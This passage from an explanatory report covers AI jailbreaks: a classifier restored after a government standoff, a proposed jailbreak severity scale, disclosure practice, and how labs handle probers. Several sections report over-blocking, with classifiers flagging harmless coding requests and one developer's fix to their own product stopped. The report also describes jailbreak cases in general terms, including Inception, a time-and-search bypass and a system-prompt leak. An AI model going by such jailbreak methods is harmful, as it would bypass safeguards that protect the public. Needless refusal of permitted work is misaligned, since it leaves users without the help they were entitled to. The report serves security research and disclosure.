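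### The repaired filter

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

Anthropic had trained this classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", a general judgement that does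 not specifically confirm the 99% figure.

Even with a 99% block rate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice the attempts would resemble one another, and 99 blocks on one account should attract attention, which is one reason Anthropic doesn't rely on a classifier alone. The 99% figure also applies only to Amazon's technique and doesn't indicate how the classifier would handle a different one.

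Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Mercor's debugging scores for Fable 5 fell sharply after its return. People who study jailbreaks also ran into the filters. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes asking Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks and being switched to Opus 4.8.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and in Anthropic's tests that model had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Going by Anthropic's own tests, blocking this behaviour took little away from attackers. The classifier is easier to justify as a wider safety margin, because it would block someone trying to build on Amazon's technique much earlier. It also addressed the government's complaint, which Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to do quickly.

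The filters were still broad three months later, in October, when Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its general models as blocking most cybersecurity work. It said the company was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. Security professionals who pass its checks can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks.

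### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained why it had considered Amazon's finding unimportant. It sorts jailbreaks by how far they get into the territory that the classifiers protect:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer from within the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless anyway. It may sometimes reach requests whose purpose is ambiguous.
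- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually considers the severity low to moderate, because the attacker can do little else with it.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Most of Amazon's results fit that category, but the exploit demonstration is harder to classify. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is listed as "low-risk dual use", meaning that it helps defenders more than attackers. Developing exploits is listed as "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic aims to block for now even though security professionals do it every day.

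By that list, Fable 5 had done something in the high-risk group. Anthropic called the reported behaviour borderline, and it could point out that a much weaker model had written the same code. That is a fair argument about danger, but a jailbreak can break an important rule without giving attackers anything they couldn't already get elsewhere.

Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that a bug bounty before the launch had produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The hour count means little by itself, as UK AISI's quick progress shows, because a few hours with a strong automated method can achieve more than hundreds by hand. Anthropic presumably didn't consider the institute's jailbreak broad enough to be universal.

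The nonprofit FAR.AI tested the repaired model by estimating the cost of jailbreaking it reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models under the same conditions, using requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A model that passes one test can still be jailbroken, however. Within days, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave, cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026).

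Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining gaps are to find, which may matter more when an attacker has limited time. It does mean companies will keep receiving jailbreak reports and will need a way to decide which are urgent.

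### The severity scale

Software companies already share a standard for rating the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. Anthropic's draft equivalent for AI, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational only) through CJS-1 (low severity) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Amazon, whose report set off the crisis, is helping to develop the scale, along with Microsoft, Google and other partners.

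The level depends on scores for four properties, or axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary scanners can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
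| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, so it is lower if an expert has to pick the few correct answers out of many wrong ones. Ease of weaponisation depends instead on how skilled the attacker has to be at prompting language models.

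The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can raise this level, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious, because the attacker would have gained access to a huge number of vulnerable systems. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the attacker would gain no new capability, because every scanner already detects it.

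Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two more of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools keeps a company from rushing to fix jailbreaks that make no difference to attackers. But those tools include other companies' models. If an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for under $300 and get the same help, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less and scores lower. This is a reasonable estimate of the extra danger from one jailbreak, but every company could use the same argument to leave jailbreaks of its own models unfixed.

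The discoverability axis affects hobbyists most directly. A technique posted on X gets the full score, while a difficult one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity score, which is accurate because more attackers can then use it. But if companies respond to high scores first, a hobbyist who wants a quick fix has a reason to publish.

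### Rating the two claims

Based on Anthropic's description, Pliny's claim would be CJS-0. The answers from another model aren't evidence about Fable 5, and the rest gave an attacker only public information, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there. The leaked system prompt doesn't count either, because Anthropic doesn't treat such leaks as a cybersecurity risk. The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to the answers about chemistry, explosives and manipulation.

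Several of those judgements are open to dispute. Only Anthropic could say which model had written each answer. Public information can still be useful to an attacker, because a model that collects and orders scattered facts may save days of work. Mitchell's summary of the scale counts a material saving of time, expertise or resources as a gain. The screenshots show only what Pliny chose to publish, and the method may be able to produce something more dangerous.

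Scoring capability gain as one instead of zero can therefore change the result a great deal, because the assessor would also have to count the other three axes. A method that anyone could copy from X would get the full discoverability score, and it might also earn points for breadth if it worked on several kinds of cyberattack. Much of the final rating would depend on whether the assessor considered a tidy summary of public facts slightly useful or not useful at all.

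Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The government would then have forced a widely used model offline over a result that counts as informational on the scale. An official who feared that the method could lead to something worse might instead use the assessor's freedom to raise the level. So the scale wouldn't have settled the dispute in June, but it would have narrowed it to the testable question of whether Amazon's method could get anything from Fable 5 that weaker models couldn't provide.

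### A place to send jailbreaks

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Reporters may also tell other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

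The company also promised a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. If it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, it will immediately start adding preliminary protections.

The programme lets someone like Pliny, who made another claim in July, have Anthropic check a result against its records before the argument becomes public. But it pays nothing and brings less attention than a post on X. It would also have covered only the cybersecurity part of Pliny's June claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made the programme so open because it was under pressure after the withdrawal, and they want the same terms for other kinds of jailbreak.

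### Objections to the scale and its status

Much of the criticism comes from longtime users of CVSS. Resilient Cyber welcomes Anthropic's four axes as a starting point but warns that a severity score is a poor guide to what an organisation should fix first. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that considers such circumstances.

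Similarly, none of the jailbreak scale's four axes measures what the model has access to, even though the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that can change a company's live systems than against one that answers customers' questions. A company that uses the model would have to work that out for itself, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did it for CVSS.

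CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic announced its proposal. They overlap with Anthropic's on breadth, the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks and how widely a technique could spread. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. UK AISI's jailbreak became much more worrying when the institute extended it from single exchanges to agent tasks. That change would directly raise the CNAS depth score, but it would count on Anthropic's scale only if it also gave the attacker more capability or made an attack easier.

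Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale, but they point out that companies grade reports about their own models and have a reason to play down the severity. They want companies to let an independent expert hear appeals. Resilient Cyber would rather have a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, maintain a common scale. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, and the author is one of its founding members, which may help explain the preference. The objection to self-grading is still a good one, because Anthropic's rating of Pliny's claim would rest on logs that only Anthropic can read.

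In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took up the idea. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum has proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS that considers capability gain, scope and how easily an attacker could use a jailbreak. The proposal could give the leading companies a common scale. It does less to address self-grading, because the companies whose models would be scored also support the Forum.

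## Independent researchers try to report jailbreaks to the labs (2025 to 2026)

Some people who find a jailbreak would rather warn the company than post it online. Anthropic's public reporting programme for Fable 5 opened only in July 2026 and covers only cyberattacks, so outsiders have had to find another way to report most jailbreaks. David Kuszmar, an AI researcher, went through a university team that handles software flaws. Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak in July 2026 but withheld the method to give companies time to respond. Both borrowed from the rules that security researchers use for software, which only partly suit jailbreaks.

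### How software companies handle a reported flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the company that makes the program and agrees not to publish for a fixed time. The company finds the faulty code, writes a patch and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes the details, so users who haven't installed the patch can learn that they need it. Without a deadline, a company could leave the flaw unfixed for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from researchers to companies, normally allows 45 days.

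Ordinary software flaws can also go unfixed for a long time. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, or the firm may have waited for the fixes before publishing, as researchers often do.

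### Two notes from Carnegie Mellon

CERT/CC told OpenAI about a ChatGPT jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published a note on it 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. The note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), credits Kuszmar with the discovery. The CERT/CC team also tried the jailbreak. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the team's prompt and showed a notice that it violated the rules, but still answered it. This suggests that one safeguard detected the request but none blocked the answer.

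This replication makes the report much stronger evidence than the screenshots Pliny posted of Fable 5, because people with no stake in the claim saw the jailbreak work. It also gave OpenAI a specific fault to look for. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the researchers for disclosing their findings. The note describes the problem as mitigated but doesn't state what OpenAI changed or whether CERT/CC tried the jailbreak again afterwards.

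On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published a second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, covering one jailbreak from Kuszmar, called Inception, and another from Jacob Liddle. Inception worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's worked on all of them except Meta AI. CERT/CC called the weakness systemic because nearly the same wording worked on each service.

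The companies had very different amounts of warning:

| Company | Told on | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

The note has no entry for Microsoft, although its Copilot is on the list of affected services. A missing statement doesn't prove that a company ignored the warning. The January note, for example, lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and records no statement from the company, even though it quotes an OpenAI spokesperson a few lines earlier. The April note says that "various" companies had sent statements and changed their services but names none of them, so someone using one of the eight services couldn't tell whether its owner had done anything.

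DeepSeek's entry is the most confusing because the company is on the list of affected services for both jailbreaks, but its status for Inception is "Not Affected". DeepSeek didn't deny that the jailbreak worked. It argued that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and that the model had made up the confidential settings it seemed to reveal. The status therefore appears to reflect a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

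Christopher Cullen wrote both notes for CERT/CC. The machine-readable version of the January note supports only two labels, "known affected" and "known not affected". These are adequate for software flaws because a given version of a program either contains the faulty code or doesn't. A lab that cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 90% to 5% fits neither label well.

CERT/CC rated the two jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that they were more dangerous because they worked on so many services. Mozilla's bug bounty 0DIN (2025) also rated a jailbreak low in severity, though it worked on models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI. It kept the report private for 123 days, from 13 March to 14 July 2025, more than twice as long as CERT/CC had waited.

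### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Kuszmar took his findings to a wider audience on 14 July 2026 with *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a professional association for engineers. He reports jailbreaks that worked on nearly all the major language models (Kuszmar, 2026). He wants companies to slow down deployment and be more open, and he calls for large-scale safety research before society becomes more dependent on these systems.

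The article opens with a much less formal test, which AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) quotes. Kuszmar and a colleague, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, were playing Fortnite when the game's talking Darth Vader explained how to count cards in a casino and produce napalm. A player who wanted to report this privately might not know where to send it, because the fault could lie with the game company, the language model's supplier, or the way the game and the model work together.

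A later dispute concerns Anthropic. According to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, the researcher and his collaborators at Carnegie Mellon found seven ways to jailbreak language models. The models' answers included recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the seven worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

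A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, he tried Inception on Claude again and found that the same prompts still worked, about 20 months after CERT/CC had first told Anthropic about the jailbreak. He says Anthropic hasn't answered his messages. He is the only source for this account, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied in public.

If the account is right, the label was wrong by November, but it may have been right when Anthropic applied it. The company replaced its models several times over those 20 months, and a fix to one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Anthropic could also have blocked only some uses of the jailbreak, or closed the report because it thought the answers gave a criminal little help. Its strongest classifiers don't cover petrol bombs or methamphetamine, but they should cover uranium enrichment, so it matters a great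 deal which questions Claude answered in the retest. A record of the model's name and the type of answer would settle much of this.

The researcher argues that even the crudest blacklist would have caught the old prompts. He is probably right, but it would have been a poor fix, since anyone could get round it by changing a few words. The old prompts would also have failed when he retested them, making the "resolved" label look accurate. Their reported success suggests that nobody at Anthropic had been running the reported prompts on new models, but it is weaker evidence about the strength of the company's defences.

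### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak that worked on all the leading models. Pliny had posted screenshots of answers from Fable 5 in June. This time Pliny withheld the technique for a disclosure period, citing fear that governments would ban more models. That fear was reasonable so soon after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

If the method worked as Pliny described, withholding it was the responsible choice, but doing so left outsiders unable to test the claim. No lab seems to have confirmed it publicly. The labs' silence is weak evidence either way, because a lab that confirmed the claim would alert attackers that a working method existed and might invite the government action that Pliny feared.

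The claim also depends on what Pliny meant by a jailbreak. FAR.AI's testers, who asked for help with serious attacks, had failed to jailbreak two leading models, including the repaired Fable 5. Anthropic said Pliny's June examples produced only public information. A method that did no more than that could work on every leading model without getting any of the answers FAR.AI's testers were looking for.

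A researcher in Pliny's position can prove part of such a claim without publishing the method, for example by writing it down and posting a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, but when the researcher later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves when the researcher had the method, but a neutral body has to test whether it works, as CERT/CC did with Kuszmar's first jailbreak.

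### Where the software rules fit badly

A lab can't fix a jailbreak by correcting one line of code or one number, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. The lab can retrain the model or tighten a classifier, but this only makes the jailbreak less likely to succeed and may cause new false positives.

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted early on that anyone could close such gaps completely. His blog post *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) discusses attack phrases that researchers had developed on two openly available models. Some also worked on other open models and, to a lesser extent, on commercial ones such as GPT-3.5. A jailbreak reported for one company's model may therefore also work on its competitors' models.

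This makes a shared deadline hard to set. If eight companies each have an independent 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 45 days, the chance that all eight finish in time is only about 17% (0.8⁸). Publishing on day 45 would expose the models of any company that hasn't finished, but waiting for the last company would let one firm delay everyone.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps users less than publishing an ordinary software flaw does. The owner of a web server can read about a flaw and install the patch the same day, but a chatbot user has nothing to install, because the lab makes the change on its own computers. If a model can be downloaded, its developer can release a safer version, but the old copies keep working and people can still jailbreak them.

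The strongest reason to publish a jailbreak is that outsiders can then check whether the company has dealt with it. They can do some of that checking without the exact prompts. Researchers could immediately publish the names of the models, the kind of harmful answer and the success rate, and withhold the prompts until the labs have had time to act.

### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

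Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its disclosure policy. A security vulnerability lets an attacker do something unauthorised to a system or its users. A behavioural flaw is a tendency of the model itself, such as flattering people or encouraging a delusion.

A case involving Grok fits the first group. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker steal other people's chats. Researchers reported it in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data when journalists wrote about it in August. The victims were ordinary users who had done nothing unusual, and each day the flaw stayed secret before a fix gave them some protection. The usual private report and deadline suit such a flaw well, even if the company misses the deadline.

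Secrecy is harder to justify for a behavioural flaw. If a chatbot tends to encourage delusions, its users benefit from knowing immediately, and an attacker gains almost nothing from the news. The company may also need months of retraining to change the behaviour, with no clear point at which the work is finished.

Jailbreaks fall between the two. They arise from the model's behaviour, as DeepSeek argued, but a published jailbreak can help an attacker immediately. The possible harm is a better guide to disclosure than the cause. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen calls for a confidential report, as a security flaw would, while one that makes a model swear can be posted on a public forum straight away. Many cases that reach labs are less clear, and a researcher without a background in biology or chemistry may be unable to tell how dangerous an answer is.

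### What makes a report useful

An open reporting channel matters most to people who have no bounty contract. It should accept every kind of jailbreak, including those that affect several companies, and it should let people send dangerous output privately. The lab also needs to tell them whether they could lose their accounts for testing in good faith, because their report is a record of breaking the rules.

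A status is useful only if the reporter can tell what it covers. AVID's *Database*, a public collection of AI failures, has one type of record for a single documented occurrence and another for a failure that recurs. A lab could draw the same distinction. It may have finished with Kuszmar's report from 2025 while the weakness behind it remained open. Four labels would cover most cases:

| Status | What the lab is telling the reporter |
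|---|---|
| Reproduced | Staff got the same result on the models named |
| Blocked | The method failed on the models named, in a stated number of tries |
| Accepted | The method works, but the lab won't act on it, for the reason given |
| Reopened | The method works again on a newer model |

The number of tries matters because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If it still succeeds once in ten attempts, a tester who tries it 20 times has about a 12% chance of seeing only failures. The tester would need 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%. The reporter needs only one clear success to show that a method marked "blocked" still works.

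A lab should therefore save each reported jailbreak and rerun it whenever the lab changes a model or classifier. Trying 500 saved jailbreaks 30 times each would take 15,000 requests, far fewer than human testers sent to any one version of Anthropic's classifiers. The lab should also test reworded versions, since a model may have learned to refuse only the original text. Software companies similarly keep a test for every bug they have fixed, in case a later change brings it back.

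A lab's reply can be short, but it needs to give the report's status, the models tested and a person to write to if the method works again. OpenAI publicly thanked Kuszmar within 45 days of his first report. By his account, his later report was given a label and then he heard nothing more, and he took the complaint to the press.

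## How labs sort and treat the people who probe them

A lab that receives a jailbreak report knows something about why the sender was testing its model. Most people who trigger a classifier never send a report, so the lab has to judge them mainly by their requests. It can warn them, make their filters stricter, ban them, or offer looser filters to those who prove who they are. A sensible choice depends on who these people usually are, which researchers have tried to find out by interviewing them and collecting their posts.

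### Who they are and what they want

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the most active people in public discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, software developers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

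Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Some wanted to expose risks before companies built products on the models, and one hoped for a job offer. Others played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a model to suggest cannibalism or give a recipe for methamphetamine. In a lab's logs, someone trying to get the recipe as a game looks much like someone who wants to make the drug.

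Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but this partly reflects how they chose their participants. They recruited people who shared their results openly and treat open sharing as part of what they were studying. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. The interviews are good evidence that many people attack models without wanting to hurt anyone, but they can't show what share of all attackers these people are.

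*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead studied what people posted. It collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, of which users had marked 1,405 as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 (3.5%) kept posting for more than 100 days and shared about nine jailbreaks each, or roughly 18% of all the jailbreaks. The busiest account posted 36 over 250 days.

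Some groups tried to keep their prompts private. One family of similar jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. On average, jailbreaks reached websites only 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. A company that watched only public sites would have learned of this family more than three months late.

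The request for secrecy shows that these users wanted the jailbreaks to keep working, but not why. A criminal has good reason to hide a useful method, and so does a hobbyist who writes stories that the filter would block. Shen and colleagues still call all 803 accounts "adversarial", including those that posted a single prompt.

Discord was still a common source of jailbreaks two years later, when *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of those it tracked had appeared there first. Most attacks failed when tested, with success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, a code-sharing site. A lab that copied every attack it found on Discord would collect mostly failures, but it could test them automatically and keep the few that worked.

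A much larger study seems to contradict the idea that jailbreakers have special skills. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) sampled about 104,000 of 2.2 million conversations and compared them on measures such as vocabulary and predictability. Jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities interested in breaking models. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that jailbreak prompts were about 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones.

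The two studies define a jailbreak differently. Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak attempt whenever software rated the user's messages as toxic, and a success when it also rated the chatbot's answer as toxic. So an angry customer who swears at a chatbot may count as a jailbreaker, while someone who politely asks for help with a nerve agent may not. The result is therefore good evidence about offensive conversations but weak evidence about skilled attacks.

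Creo and colleagues had only one dataset that covered a long enough period to show change over time. In it, the toxicity of the answers fell in June 2023 and stayed lower, while the users' messages hardly changed. The researchers attribute the fall to model updates. If they are right, the developer reduced the harm without banning anyone or changing how people behaved.

### Rules, stricter filters and bans

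OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid users from bypassing their safeguards. Looking for a jailbreak usually breaks this rule, even if the person plans to report it, but asking "What is protein?" to see whether a filter blocks it does not. Anthropic's usage policy makes an exception for people it has authorised in advance, which covers contest participants but not most hobbyists.

Anthropic's penalties come in steps. It may apply stricter filters to repeat offenders, then lift them after a period with few or no violations. It can also ban an account. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, repeated violations are one reason for a ban, and people who think they were banned by mistake can fill out an appeal form.

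Stricter filters are a good first response because the company can reverse them without the user doing anything. They work badly if the company counts classifier flags instead of confirmed violations. If the 43 blocks in the exam-question test of Fable 5 had made the filter stricter, the tester would have got more blocks and looked more suspicious.

Bug bounties permit testing only for the flaws they cover. When Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it left out jailbreaks and told people to report them through the products' feedback tools. Anthropic's public programme for Fable 5 accepts jailbreaks, but only those involving cyberattacks. A hobbyist has to check a programme's scope before starting, because a test that one company would thank them for can bring a warning from another.

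### Verified access and its price

Labs also loosen filters for people they have checked. OpenAI began doing so for security work in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes stronger basic safeguards for all users and a trial of easier access for defenders. OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Approved users can look for vulnerabilities, analyse malicious software and check fixes, but need further approval for riskier work such as developing exploits.

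Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Developing exploits, authorised attacks on an organisation's systems | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
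| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, in a review involving the US government | None |

A hobbyist can therefore apply only for Defense Access. The applicant needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. By default, the company keeps members' data to watch for misuse. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

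Anthropic's programme helps people whose ordinary work looks like hacking, such as someone hunting for bugs in another company's software under that company's rules. It doesn't appear to give them permission to test Claude's own safeguards, because Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. Individuals have fewer options in biology, where Anthropic offers its looser filters only to approved organisations.

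The checks have caused complaints. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, a developer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a problem with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. The developer objected to handing over a passport or other ID, waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data retention, and possibly still being turned down. They switched to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and it confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

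This is one person's account, without the request or the error message, so an outsider can't tell what triggered the block. Some of the objections have partial answers. Under an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic aimed for a decision within seven business days, and it now aims for two days for Defense Access. Anthropic also says that a contractor called Persona stores the ID images instead of Anthropic, though Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example during an appeal.

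The objection to data retention is harder to answer. An unknown vulnerability in popular software can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and anyone who steals the record of it could attack users before a fix exists. According to SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, Paolo Stagno of the company Crowdfense said that his colleagues use leading cloud models mainly to understand how programs work, and prefer to look for flaws with models on their own computers.

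An ID check also doesn't show what somebody intends. It mainly makes a later ban more effective, because a person who has shown a passport can't easily open a new account under another name. As the developer pointed out, it does little against a criminal who never applies and uses a downloadable model instead. Such models are usually some months behind the best ones, though.

Approved researchers can still be blocked. SecurityLab reports that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said this matters to defenders because it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, since some flaws turn out to be unreachable in practice.

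Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the problem in a September email to a member of its programme. The company told the member to check that the right account had access and that the approval covered the work, and then to report the block on a special form as a suspected false positive. Such a report is more useful than an anonymous complaint, because the company already knows who sent it and what work it has approved.

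### What happens when a lab treats probers as threats

Treating probers as threat actors makes sense if most of them are dangerous or if the lab can pick out the dangerous ones accurately. Suppose a lab's classifiers have repeatedly flagged 1,000 accounts, and 10 of them (1%) belong to people who mean harm. The lab writes a rule that identifies 90% of the malicious users and wrongly selects 5% of the other 990. If the lab bans everyone the rule selects, it bans 9 malicious users and about 50 others. Only about 15% of the bans are right, although the rule classifies almost 95% of the accounts correctly.

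This is the same problem classifiers have with single requests, but a mistake does more harm. A person can rephrase a question after losing one answer, but losing an account may also cut them off from a tool they need for work, while an attacker may already have a second account.

The lab can improve the result by adding a second check or by starting with better evidence. In the second row of the table, a human reviewer checks everyone the rule picks out. The reviewer is as accurate as the rule, and their errors are unrelated to the rule's. In the third row, the lab applies the original rule to a group flagged on stronger evidence, 20% of whom mean harm.

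| 1,000 flagged accounts | Malicious users | Right bans | Wrong bans | Share of bans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| Rule, then human review | 10 | about 8 | 2 or 3 | 77% |
| Rule alone, stronger reasons for flagging | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

Human review overturns nearly all the wrong bans and about one correct one. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a reviewer who reads the same alarming requests would tend to make the same mistakes as the rule. Giving the reviewer different evidence, such as how the person paid or what they wrote in an appeal, would help more.

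Even the first row might be acceptable for a very dangerous subject. A lab could argue that wrongly banning 50 people is justified if it stops 9 who want to make a pathogen. That argument would be hard to make for violent fiction. The lab can also match the penalty to its certainty, for example by temporarily applying stricter filters to people the rule flags and banning them only after a review.

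All these figures are invented, and the real share of malicious users could be much higher or lower than 1%. A lab could estimate it by having trained staff examine a random sample of flagged accounts. If the share is near 1%, a sample of 300 would contain about three malicious users, so the lab would need a larger sample to distinguish 1% from 2%. The interviews and forum studies were done without access to the labs' records, so they can't be used to estimate this share.

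### What unpaid testers can and can't do

The best evidence for treating hobbyists as an informal red team comes from professionals. Inie and colleagues interviewed some members of companies' official red teams, one of whom recalled trying an academic method first, then starting over and doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. Hobbyists had built up a stock of working ideas that a company could read for free.

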